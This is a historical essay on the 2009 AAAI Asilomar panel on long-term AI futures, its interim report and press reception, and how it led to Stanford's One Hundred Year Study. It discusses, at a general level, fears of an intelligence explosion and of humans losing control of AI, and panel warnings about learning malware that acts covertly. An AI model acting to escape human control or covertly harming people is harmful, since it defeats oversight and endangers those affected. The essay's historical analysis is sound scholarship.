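# The 2009 AAAI Asilomar panel and the origins of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI

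## Why AAAI set up a panel on AI's long-term future, and how it worked (2008 to February 2009)

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a one-year study, in 2008 and 2009, of how success in artificial intelligence (AI) might eventually affect society. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's leading scholarly society. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origin of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) to this panel. AI100 is an endowed programme at Stanford University that reports on the state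 of AI about every five years.

### The open world and the singularity

The theme of Horvitz's presidency was "AI in the Open World". Horvitz used the phrase in two senses in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), the presidential address to AAAI's conference in Chicago that July. The first was a technical sense from logic, where an open-world system allows that a statement may be true even if no observer knows it is, while a closed-world system treats whatever it cannot establish as false. Horvitz extended the term to any system designed on the assumption that its model of the world is incomplete, with some means of coping with the gaps. The second sense was the world outside the laboratory, where AI systems work on real problems among people and organisations.

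Together, the two senses make a fair case for studying consequences. A system with an incomplete picture of the world will sometimes meet situations its designers did not foresee, and once it is in use, its mistakes harm other people. Horvitz did connect the theme with the panel, but the record of that connection is from much later. The slides of Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, place the panel under the presidency's theme, beside a line on societal influences. The abstract of the 2008 address does not mention a panel.

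Horvitz gave a different reason in 2009, when John Markoff interviewed him for the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. He spoke of "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who were very worried about intelligent machines, and said that AI researchers would sooner or later have to give some assessment of their own. He compared the mood to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will ascend to heaven. As examples, Markoff named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected very intelligent machines to extend life and create wealth, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who found the same prospect unnerving. The interview took place after the Asilomar meeting, so it is also a recollection, though from only months later.

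AAAI's charge, the text that set out the panel's task, named two older writers who had preceded Kurzweil and Joy. One was I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, a blog post of July 2009, reproduces Good's 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and these could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

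The argument depends on how large each improvement is and how quickly the next one follows, and Good's definition specifies neither. A commenter on *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that a sequence of numbers can increase forever and still have a finite limit, so the intelligence of successive machines could keep rising without passing a certain level.

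The other writer was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who popularised the term "singularity". He meant the moment when people create machines more intelligent than themselves, after which change comes so fast that the human era ends. An intelligence explosion, which is often mentioned alongside the singularity, is a feedback loop in machine design that might cause this break in history.

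Horvitz knew this literature well enough to explain it to the press. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) suggested that Markoff had found Good's work through Wikipedia, but Markoff replied in the comments that the history came from his interview with Horvitz. Good died on 5 April 2009, six weeks after the panel met.

### The charge

AAAI wrote the panel's charge in the future tense, as a plan of work. A blogger copied it from AAAI's home page on 8 August 2009, after the Asilomar meeting had ended, and found it more ambitious than Markoff's article had suggested. AAAI still posts the same text.

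The panel's first task was to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human abilities "along a variety of dimensions". With that wording, the panel did not have to date a single moment when AI reaches human level, since a machine can surpass people at one task and trail them at another for decades. The panel was also to consider how simultaneous successes in several areas might disrupt society.

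The next topic was loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. AAAI wanted "a review and response to concerns" and, more broadly, some thought about foundational changes in the world. The charge mentions Good's and Vinge's writings in the same paragraph as popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and the panel's report was to cover both the myths and the possible realities behind people's anxieties. The panel therefore had to find out whether an argument such as Good's was sound and also answer the public on behalf of the profession. It could do the second job well or badly whether or not the argument was sound.

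The panel's charge also covered socioeconomic, legal and ethical issues, and changes in how people perceive machine intelligence and relate to computers. Markoff's example of such changes was a machine as intelligent as one's spouse.

Finally, AAAI wanted the panel to consider two kinds of rule. The first was guidelines for researchers, and the second was policies that "constrain or bias" the behaviour of autonomous systems, as Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human being. Markoff reported an example of the first kind, that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory, alongside Horvitz's remarks on guiding research.

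In 2014 Horvitz described the task more mildly, saying he had asked the panel to reflect on the opportunities ahead, look for potential "rough edges" and pick out topics for further study. His account no longer included public talk of a singularity as a reason for the panel. Both versions fit the panel's broad charge, but the 2009 documents give much more prominence to the worry about control.

### Members, focus groups and the meeting

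The panel had twenty-five members, including the two chairs. All were AI specialists of some kind, and Horvitz and Selman (2009) described them as "leading AI researchers" in their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. The panel would weigh the claims of outsiders, but the best-known of them, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, were not members.

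The panel worked in three focus groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which dealt with the intelligence explosion and loss of control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges".

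Those are the titles on AAAI's page, but some later changed. By August 2009 Horvitz and Selman were calling Tambe's group the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges", and the title of McAllester's group no longer included "Guidelines". IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for a public briefing in July, still includes both "guidelines" and "the nature and timing of disruptive advances". A division between near-term and long-term matters seems to have replaced the question of timing, which came first in the charge.

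In a conversation that Computational Complexity reported in July 2009, McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity but said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became actually helpful. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. This is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The panel as a whole was sceptical of such an explosion, even though a believer chaired the relevant group. His role is some evidence against the idea that Horvitz and Selman had picked a like-minded panel, although his remarks date from after the meeting and he may have held these views more or less firmly before it.

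The members talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. AAAI's caption to a group photograph dates the meeting to the weekend of 21–22 February, while Markoff's article gives the following Wednesday, 25 February. Horvitz and Selman wrote only that it was at the end of the month. AAAI's date is the better one to follow because AAAI organised the meeting and its date is more specific.

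The caption names 19 attendees but leaves out six panel members: Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone. It is strong evidence that the 19 attended, but weaker evidence that the six did not, since they may have been there but not in the photograph. If the caption lists everyone who attended, Grosz and Stone, who later chaired AI100's first Standing Committee and first Study Panel respectively, knew of the Asilomar discussions only second-hand.

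A later description differs from these records on the meeting's length and the panel's membership. In the preface to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the study's Standing Committee described a three-day meeting and a panel of AI experts and scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. The caption gives the meeting's length as two days. The third day could have been an evening of arrivals, but the 2009 documents don't mention one.

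Two people on the membership list could be the scholars in the 2016 description. Margaret Boden was a cognitive scientist trained in philosophy, and Edwina Rissland, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was a computer scientist who worked on legal reasoning. The description therefore has some basis, but it suggests a wider mix than the list supports. Horvitz and Selman had called the group "thoughtful computer scientists", and their interim report recommends engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which would be odd if the panel already included several. Four of the seven people who signed the 2016 preface had been on the panel, including Horvitz, so the discrepancy looks like imprecise memory after seven years rather than an outsider's mistake.

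AAAI held the meeting in private, and some attendees first discussed it with other scientists in July. Mitchell then told The New York Times that he had gone in very optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out more. He singled out the amount of data that companies and others collect about people's private lives, rather than superintelligence.

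### The 1975 precedent

Asilomar already had a place in the history of science. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genetic material from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. A group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg feared that careless use could be dangerous and called for an international moratorium, as Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. Cobb writes in *As Gods* (2022) that the moratorium began in July 1974 and lasted about eight months. In February 1975 around 140 academic researchers, along with journalists and company scientists, met at Asilomar to work out how the experiments could go ahead safely, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. They agreed on containment rules and ruled out some experiments.

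Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had chosen the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its symbolism. They adopted the general aim that scientists should accept social responsibility for their work, and a model for the final product, a crisp report that both scientists and the public could digest. They added that "the symbolism stops there".

The chairs saw less urgency in AI in 2009 than in genetics in 1975, when biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genetic material and met during a moratorium. AI had no moratorium, and the chairs described its progress as "relatively graceful", noting that AI scientists themselves openly found the pace somewhat disappointing. But more AI systems were going into practical use, some on a large scale, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were giving developers outside research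 access to advanced methods. Some panelists attributed the sense of urgency to non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

This was the biggest difference from 1975, when the alarm had come from the people doing the experiments. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman also recalled that warnings of risk came from outside AI and that panelists found them too alarmist. But he also wrote that the meeting was "modeled after" the one in 1975, a closer comparison than the chairs had accepted at the time. Markoff, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), also says the AI researchers followed the biologists' example. Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), accused AAAI of "milking the symbolic connection".

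The chairs left out differences that affected what each meeting could achieve. The biologists had a definite class of experiments to permit or forbid, and a funder able to enforce the rules. Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the US National Institutes of Health, which pays for nearly all basic medical research in the country, began setting up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA immediately after the biologists' meeting. AAAI, a membership society, had no comparable power to enforce rules, and in 2009 nobody could have named a specific AI experiment to forbid.

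Journalists took part in the 1975 discussions, while AAAI met behind closed doors. The biologists kept ethics off their agenda, and Berg told Clarke, in *Warnings* (2017), that they had done so on purpose. AAAI had a focus group on ethics and law.

Berg, by then a Nobel laureate, also commented on the AI meeting for Markoff's article. He said scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition harden. Once the two sides are entrenched, as they had become over genetically modified food, he said, "people talk right past each other".

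## What the interim report concluded, and how it was received (July 2009 to 2012)

The panel first presented its work publicly on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, California. The press began covering it ten days later, and Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August. The first commentators were therefore mostly reacting to a newspaper article and had no text from the panel to check it against.

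AAAI's interim report is only a few pages long and doesn't attribute opinions to named panelists. The chairs began by reporting that members expected AI to do a great deal of good in healthcare, transport, education, commerce, information retrieval and scientific research. They then discussed the three focus groups in turn.

### Pace, concerns and control

McAllester's group started from the hopes and fears of lay people, which the chairs divided into utopian and catastrophic. Kurzweil's writings on the singularity were their example of the utopian kind, and novels and films about robots running out of control were their example of the catastrophic kind. The chairs thought both kinds frighten people because they involve radical change and often a loss of control over machines. The group also felt that the public, science fiction writers and futurists focused on these extremes and overlooked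 the more ordinary opportunities and difficulties of putting AI to use.

This account leaves out some of the people who had raised the concern. AAAI's charge had cited the statistician Good and the mathematician Vinge, but the interim report mentions neither. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs didn't say whose it was or what the panelists found wrong with it.

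The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The word "overall" allows for dissent, and McAllester presumably dissented, because he said that July that a singularity would definitely come.

The panel made three recommendations. The first, which had wide support, was for more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, so that they produce fewer surprises. Verifying a program means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that it stays within a stated specification. Horvitz wrote in 2014 that the panel had reviewed existing work of this kind, which he described as more formal, modern versions of Asimov's Laws.

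Only "some panelists" made the second recommendation, which was to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify the forms it might take. Technical work could then help show how likely each form was and what risks came with it.

A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity showed that summer that whether machines can keep building more intelligent machines depends on how intelligence is defined. If a machine's intelligence is the set of problems it can solve given unlimited time, no machine can build a more intelligent one, because the first could simulate the second and so solve everything the second can. If intelligence is what a machine can solve in a reasonable time, this objection fails, because the simulation may be far too slow. The commenter imagined a series of computers, each a million times faster than the last, in which every computer can build its immediate successor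 but would take too long to build the one after that. An endless series of improvements is therefore at least consistent with the second definition. The commenter left open whether anyone could build such computers in the physical world.

The third recommendation was to tell people and organisations about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were comfortable. The group also wanted to teach outsiders about AI's promise and turn attention to problems that researchers could act on sooner.

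### Privacy, collaboration and criminal use

Tambe's group on shorter-term challenges made the most concrete proposals. One was to use AI to protect privacy. Researchers had already worked on ways for companies to personalise their services without compromising customers' privacy, and the panel wanted them to redouble that effort.

The panel also proposed investing more in collaboration between people and machines, including smooth transfers of control from one to the other. A transfer can go wrong even with simple automation. In 2014, Horvitz gave the example of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose autopilot was compensating for a failed engine in 1985. Soon after the captain disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The panel also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The two proposals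 are related because a person who takes over from a machine needs to know its goals and uncertainties.

The group's main worry was deliberate misuse by individuals, organisations and hostile governments. The chairs described malware that could learn and reason about a person or organisation over a long period, using more and more channels of information, and then take damaging actions in secret. They knew of no such attack, but they advised starting research in security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling (the methods by which software infers a person's habits and aims) before there was evidence of any crime.

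### Ethics and law

Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions or advise people on them. AAAI's interim report gives two examples, choosing a medical therapy and targeting weapons. Members discussed whether existing law was adequate, and especially who would be liable if an autonomous system caused damage that nobody had foreseen. Liability is hard to assign in such cases because negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person should have foreseen, and an autonomous system in unfamiliar conditions may act in ways that neither its maker nor its owner expected. The chairs reported the problem but did not propose an answer.

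The group also discussed machines that imitate feeling, such as a robot that might appear to care for someone or to have moods "when such feelings do not exist in reality". The chairs asked what this would imply but left the question to further research, and they wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to take part.

The interim report omits two subjects in AAAI's charge to the panel. AAAI had asked about socioeconomic issues, but the chairs wrote nothing about jobs. It had also asked the panel to consider guidelines for researchers, and the chairs neither proposed any nor explained why not. The panel may well have discussed both subjects. Horvitz's 2016 slides list "research guidelines, relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings, next to "differences" over the rise of superintelligence. If the slides are accurate, the panel was more divided than the 2009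 text suggests. But superintelligence had become a much more respectable subject by 2016, and the August 2009 text is better evidence of what the chairs were willing to publish at the time.

### How well the reasoning holds up

The weakest part of the interim report is its advice on reassuring the public. The chairs recommended explaining why scientists were comfortable, but they didn't give the reasons. They had said they wanted a document for both scientists and the public, so the report was the obvious place to include them.

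They didn't attach a probability or a time period to "low likelihood" either. Without a time period, two people with different views could both sign a statement that radical outcomes are unlikely. One might put the chance of an intelligence explosion within twenty years at one in a hundred and still agree with McAllester that it will happen eventually. The other might think it impossible. A member of the public who read the statement would not know which of them to believe.

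There is also some tension between saying that an event is unlikely and asking for research into how likely it is, though the two are compatible in principle. A doctor can tell a patient that a lump is probably harmless and still order a biopsy. But the doctor knows what a tumour is, whereas some of the panelists thought that nobody had properly defined an intelligence explosion, and it is hard to judge the odds of something undefined. That vagueness is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently expects an explosion, but it doesn't justify equal confidence that there will be none. The chairs attributed the outreach to "the group" and the call for a definition to "some panelists", so the tension probably arose because they were combining the views of people who disagreed.

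The panel also took the same attitude toward three different things. An intelligence explosion would probably bring some risk of losing control, but people could lose control of AI systems without one, for instance by relying on many automated systems that nobody fully understands. Slow research progress is a reason to doubt that machines will soon design better machines, but it is a much weaker reason not to worry about losing control, since the chairs observed that reliance on automation was growing and that applications were spreading faster than before.

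The chairs had no evidence that anyone had built malware that learns, but they concluded that researchers should start work on defences at once. When they found no evidence of large-scale loss of control, they concluded that the public needed reassurance. This difference can be defended, because ordinary malware and the criminals who profit from it already existed, and the path to a more intelligent kind was short and easy to see. Nobody in 2009 could describe in any detail how a machine might get beyond human control. The panel also asked for research on verification, which would help with loss of control if it ever became a real danger. Still, the chairs never explained why they responded to a lack of evidence with precaution on malware and reassurance on loss of control.

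In the panel's defence, this was an interim summary, and the panelists expected a fuller report to follow. It recorded the judgement of two dozen accomplished researchers, and expert judgement is evidence even when the experts don't explain their reasoning. At the time, people in the field openly called its pace somewhat disappointing, and no system could do anything like the work of an AI researcher. Selman later summed up the mood as a need for careful study but no urgent need to act, which was reasonable in early 2009. This defence is stronger for the decade or so after 2009 than for the more distant future, because researchers can infer little about what will be possible in forty years from how hard current problems are. AAAI had set up the panel to think about the long term.

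The interim report contains no dated forecast, although AAAI's charge to the panel listed "the nature and timing of potential AI successes" first and included the phrase "making predictions about outcomes". The chairs came closest when they remarked that AI researchers would lead numerous innovations over the next several decades. They could have given rough dates for separate abilities, such as driving a car or translating speech, without committing themselves on human-level intelligence. Perhaps they were wary because earlier predictions about AI had so often failed, but they gave no reason. As a result, nobody can check the panel's sense of timing against what happened later. Horvitz's 2016 slides include, as a shorter-term finding, the advice to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning, but nothing in the 2009 text corresponds to it, and the chairs described progress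 in the field as "relatively graceful".

### The briefing and the press

The session in Pasadena lasted an hour. According to IJCAI's programme, Horvitz and Selman moderated, and six members presented highlights of the deliberations: Dietterich, Mitchell, Rissland, Tambe, Waltz and David Parkes of Harvard University. McAllester, the member most openly convinced that a singularity would come, was the only focus group chair not on the list, though he may simply have been unable to attend. AAAI still has the briefing slides on its website, beside the chairs' report.

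AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a web page about the study, lists two press articles. They are Markoff's "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" in The New York Times (25 July) and New Scientist's "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" (27 July). Both headlines emphasized danger. The Times headline alone would have given readers nearly the opposite of the panel's view, which was that outsiders worried too much about machines outsmarting people.

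The distortion grew as other outlets repeated the story. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* (2009) reported that a growing number of scientists thought dangerous AI would soon be something to fear, and that the researchers hoped for guidelines like those the geneticists had drawn up. It also quoted a retort from the investor Chris Dixon, who wrote that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress, not worried about too much". Gizmodo called the result a split decision. Dixon meant to mock the Times, but the chairs said much the same about the pace of research a few weeks later.

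Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post on Computational Complexity, thought the Times article read like bad science fiction, although he knew several of the panelists and considered them reasonable people. He doubted a singularity because he believed that humans are more than Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of what any computer can do, and have a self-awareness and reasoning ability that computers will never have. Several of his readers asked him to state this more formally, and one compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that no laboratory could ever make an organic compound. If Fortnow was right, a singularity could never happen, whereas the slow progress that the chairs described would only delay it. The chairs never said which kind of doubt the panelists had.

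Specialists in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account, made a different criticism. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) looked at the list of members and wrote that nobody from their field had been there. They had just published a book on the subject, so they had an interest in saying this, but they had a point. The panel reviewed research on rules of behaviour for autonomous machines without, on their account, anyone from the field most directly concerned with it.

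*Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* did not find the meeting "terribly interesting", judging from Markoff's article. Two weeks later, after reading AAAI's more ambitious charge, the same blogger wrote: "They're taking this seriously. I'm impressed." But the charge only stated what the panel intended to do. Once AAAI had put the interim report online, a commenter pointed to it under the post. The report fell short of the charge on timing, jobs and guidelines for research.

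In 2010 a member of an online forum quoted the interim report's passage about low likelihood and the comfort of scientists, and complained of finding nothing from the panel to justify that position. The interim report itself contains no such justification.

### The 2012 reprint and the final report

In 2012 Springer reprinted AAAI's interim report in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays, with two short commentaries. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, wrote the critical one. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and argued that without one, researchers inevitably fall back on a narrow idea of what AI is. If so, the slow progress that best justifies the panel's scepticism might also have limited what its members could imagine.

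Arel thought that a conceptual breakthrough could well come in the near future, probably inspired by neuroscience. He cited "deep machine learning", which uses layered architectures somewhat like those of the neocortex, as a promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines were possible, and to ask how long people would have before they lost control of how such machines developed, and how to keep the technology out of hostile hands. He also warned that a machine with human-level intelligence need not behave like a human being. He wrote that dismissing these possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

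Like the chairs, Arel gave no probability, and "dismissing" is a little strong for a panel that had asked for research on the subject. But his proposal did not depend on how likely human-level AI was, since people can study its consequences without first agreeing on that. The panel, by its own account, had spent its effort on assessing popular expectations.

Vinge wrote the other commentary, which was friendlier than one might expect. He especially agreed that AI research is only one part of a much larger human undertaking, because demand for better computing, communication and automation comes from almost everywhere. He also agreed that better tools for collaboration were valuable, and went further than the panel by calling them the most important means of securing a good outcome. He thought the singularity differed from climate change because discussion of it was only partly about avoiding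 disaster, and more and more people would join that discussion, mostly for happy reasons. Vinge didn't mention the panel's claim that radical outcomes were unlikely, but this doesn't mean he accepted it, since he was listing the points he most agreed with.

The abstract of the 2012 reprint repeats the 2009 text's statement that the final report "has not yet been issued", which the publisher may have copied without checking. According to *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, a report was understood in July 2009 to be due late that year. AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report, the briefing slides and Markoff's article, but to no later document. No final report has come to light.

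## From a one-year panel to a hundred-year study at Stanford (2009 to 2016)

Five years after the Asilomar meeting, Horvitz asked Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI. He gave his reasons in a 2014 document, "Reflections and Framing", usually called the framing memo. It opens with the 2008–09 panel and ends with a list of 18 topics for the new programme, AI100.

### The argument of the framing memo

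Horvitz observed that many of the matters the panel had discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting", and concluded that a long programme would be valuable. This reason alone does not justify a century, since a subject too large for a weekend at Asilomar might need only three years and a bigger staff. Horvitz gave a further reason in Stanford's public announcement, which domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015) reproduces. He said the process had to be an enduring one because it is difficult "to anticipate all of the opportunities and issues". If new questions keep arising, a single study cannot address them all.

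He then explained that a long programme, unlike a short one, could follow the field for decades and build an archive for later groups. The first of his 18 topics includes how well people have predicted advances in AI. Later groups can answer that from an archive if earlier groups leave predictions definite enough to check, but the panel's interim report contained none. AI100's first authors had instructions to look fifteen years ahead, to 2030. In the preface to their report, the Standing Committee, which oversees AI100, hoped that later generations would find its failures as useful as its successes.

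Horvitz also wanted the programme to study missed benefits as well as risks. Some AI methods had already proved useful in healthcare, education and transport but were not widely used, and he believed the delay wasted money and lives. This was sensible, because a group that looks only for harm done by machines will miss deaths that machines could have prevented.

But he went further and wrote that delays and missed opportunities would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced. He gave no estimate of either. The claim is plausible for the AI of 2014, which could do more good in hospitals than it was doing and had little power to cause a catastrophe. It is much harder to defend over a century, because the concerns then include loss of control, and even a small chance of a very large harm could outweigh the missed opportunities. Horvitz listed loss of control as an open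 question for AI100 to study, but he assumed part of the answer when he made this comparison.

The last step was to choose a host, and Horvitz settled on a university as the most stable home for such a long study. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering who became AI100's faculty director, said in the announcement that nobody could be sure what AI would mean in 30 to 70 years or how to study it, but that it was "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". Stanford also had strong programmes in law, ethics, psychology, medicine and neuroscience, whereas AAAI was a society for a single field.

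These reasons favour a university, but several would have qualified. Horvitz had earned his doctorate and medical degree at Stanford, where he and Altman were students together, and the announcement listed his background among the reasons for the choice.

### The proposal and the endowment

According to the framing memo, Horvitz took his proposal to colleagues at Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted it in June after much discussion. A statement of intention, reproduced in Horvitz's 2016 slides, followed in July. AI100 was to support "a longitudinal study of influences of AI advances on people and society", centred on periodic studies ending in assessments and recommendations. Stanford announced the programme in December.

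The New York Times put the beginning earlier. According to its December 2014 article, excerpted in the blog post *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*, Horvitz approached Stanford's president, John Hennessy, "last year", which would be 2013. Both dates could be right if he spoke with Hennessy informally before making a proposal. If they conflict, the memo is more reliable, since Horvitz was writing about his own recent actions.

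The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) at first described Horvitz and Hennessy as working out the idea for the study together. The newspaper then corrected the article to say that Horvitz had brought the idea to Hennessy, who supported it.

Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded AI100. The announcement called it a "private philanthropic initiative", which distinguished their gift from anything Microsoft might have paid for. Neither the announcement nor the memo gives the amount. Horvitz's slides describe AI100 as "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists". An endowment normally spends its investment returns and keeps the capital, so AI100 need not stop when its hundred years end in 2115.

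Horvitz conceived the programme, paid for it, wrote its founding document and sat on its Standing Committee ex officio. Barbara Grosz, the Harvard computer scientist who chaired the first committee, called the document the "Donors' 'Framing Memo'" in her slides for a 2015 session at IJCAI. A donor with so many roles could easily steer the results. The structure of AI100 limits this, because the committee chooses the subject of each study and a separate Study Panel writes the report. Horvitz told The Stanford Daily that the 18 topics were only an initial framing and might change.

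The first study gives limited evidence of that independence, because the committee did not treat the donor's list of topics as binding. Warfare was one of Horvitz's topics, but the committee chose to focus on life in North American cities, which left military uses outside the study's scope.

### How the two designs differed

The preface to AI100's first report describes the programme as "modeled on" the Asilomar study. The two are clearly alike in some ways, but Horvitz and his colleagues changed most of the features that had made the earlier project fragile.

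| Feature | 2008–09 panel | AI100 in its first round |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a year | At least a hundred years, with about a year for each study |
| Sponsor | AAAI, through its president | Stanford, with a gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz |
| Oversight | Two co-chairs, one of them the president who commissioned the panel | A seven-member Standing Committee with rotating membership, and a faculty director |
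| Participants | 25 AI specialists | A 17-member Study Panel of AI experts and scholars of law, political science, policy and economics |
| Division of work | Three focus groups, on the shorter term, the longer term, and ethics and law | Eight areas of city life, such as transport and healthcare |
| Output | An interim report of a few pages and a one-hour briefing | A full report for the public, industry, governments and researchers |
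| Archive | No plan for one in the charge | A public digital archive at Stanford |
| Repetition | No plan for it in the charge | A new study every five years |

The change in oversight may matter most. Horvitz had commissioned the 2008–09 panel, co-chaired it and co-written its only known report. His term as AAAI's president ended in 2009, and no permanent body was responsible for ensuring that the final report appeared. AI100's Standing Committee continues after each Study Panel finishes, and it is responsible for recruiting the next panel, telling relevant organisations about the findings and remaining available to discuss them. The committee could therefore notice if a report failed to appear, though it could still commission a poor one.

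One of the 2009 focus groups dealt specifically with long-term outcomes and control, but the first AI100 study had no equivalent. The Standing Committee asked about daily life in cities over the next fifteen years, and the Study Panel chose eight areas of city life to examine. This made the study more concrete, but it left no natural place for outcomes that might arrive after 2030 or that belonged to no particular area of city life.

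The two projects also differed in focus. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote that Horvitz had intended the 2008–09 panel as "a largely field-internal reflection", while AI100 was to balance discussion within the field against work with other disciplines and society. Their description of the earlier panel fits its membership list better than the one in the 2016 preface. But it understates the panel's interest in the public: AAAI's charge had asked for a response to popular anxieties, and the chairs wanted a report that lay readers could use.

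AI100 partly achieved the mix of disciplines that the panel had recommended. Its first Standing Committee included Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, and its first Study Panel included Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist. The 2009 panel had also recommended ethicists and psychologists in its interim report, but AI100's description of the 17 Study Panel members includes neither.

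### A hurried first study

According to Grosz and Stone, AI100's organisers had expected to have several years to shape the project, choose a topic for the first study and find people from the social sciences and humanities. Within months they decided that AI was entering daily life, and attracting public scrutiny, too quickly to wait that long. The committee wrote its charge in the summer of 2015 and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the Study Panel, which began work that autumn.

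The members held online brainstorming sessions to settle the topics. They drafted sections of the report over a full day at AAAI's conference in February 2016, revised them, and agreed on the main messages at a final meeting at IJCAI in July. Grosz and Stone date that last meeting to 2017, which must be a mistake, since the report came out on 1 September 2016. The 2009 panel had worked in a similar way, with members talking remotely for months before a short meeting in person.

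Grosz and Stone acknowledged that, because of the hurry, the Study Panel was less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted, which some readers noticed. The panel also limited itself to North American cities, partly because it did not have time to consider how much cities differ around the world. The committee later added members from the social sciences and humanities and began to plan a more inclusive process.

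Even five years between reports proved long for such a fast-moving field. After the first report, AI100 started the AI Index, an annual collection of measures of AI's activity, technical progress and effects on society. The Index published its first report in December 2017.

### What became of the panel's topics

In the framing memo, Horvitz credited the 2009 study by name under three of the 18 topics. Under the topic of law, he cited its discussion of liability for what autonomous systems do. Under criminal uses of AI, he cited its warning about malware that learns, and he extended the idea to programs that follow a person across several devices and services and run experiments to improve their skills. He called this "criminal AI". The interim report describes the threat but does not use that phrase.

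The third credit was under safety and autonomy, for the panel's review of methods to specify and verify safe behaviour. Here Horvitz added a question from the theme of his AAAI presidency, which was whether a system in the open world could recognise that it does not know enough to act and ask a person for help. Verification alone cannot settle this, because a proof that a program stays within its specification is of limited use in a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the specification.

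Other topics have obvious counterparts in the 2009 text, though Horvitz did not mention the panel when discussing them. They include privacy, collaboration between people and machines, the ethics of systems with human-like qualities, and communication with the public. The use of AI in weapons, which was a single example in the interim report, became a separate topic with questions about military competition and international conventions.

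Horvitz also brought back two subjects that AAAI had assigned to the panel but the chairs had left out of their interim report. Under economics, he asked how AI might replace or redistribute human work, and under technical trends, he asked what to expect in the near term and further ahead. He did not include a topic on guidelines for researchers, which the interim report had also omitted.

Several topics had little or no precedent in the interim report. One was the slow adoption of useful AI, which followed from the memo's argument about missed benefits. Another was democracy and freedom of thought. Horvitz pointed to recent reports that American political campaigns had used machine learning to influence voters, and he asked what would happen if people could design such persuasion to escape notice. He also included human cognition, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and asked whether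 machines might one day be conscious.

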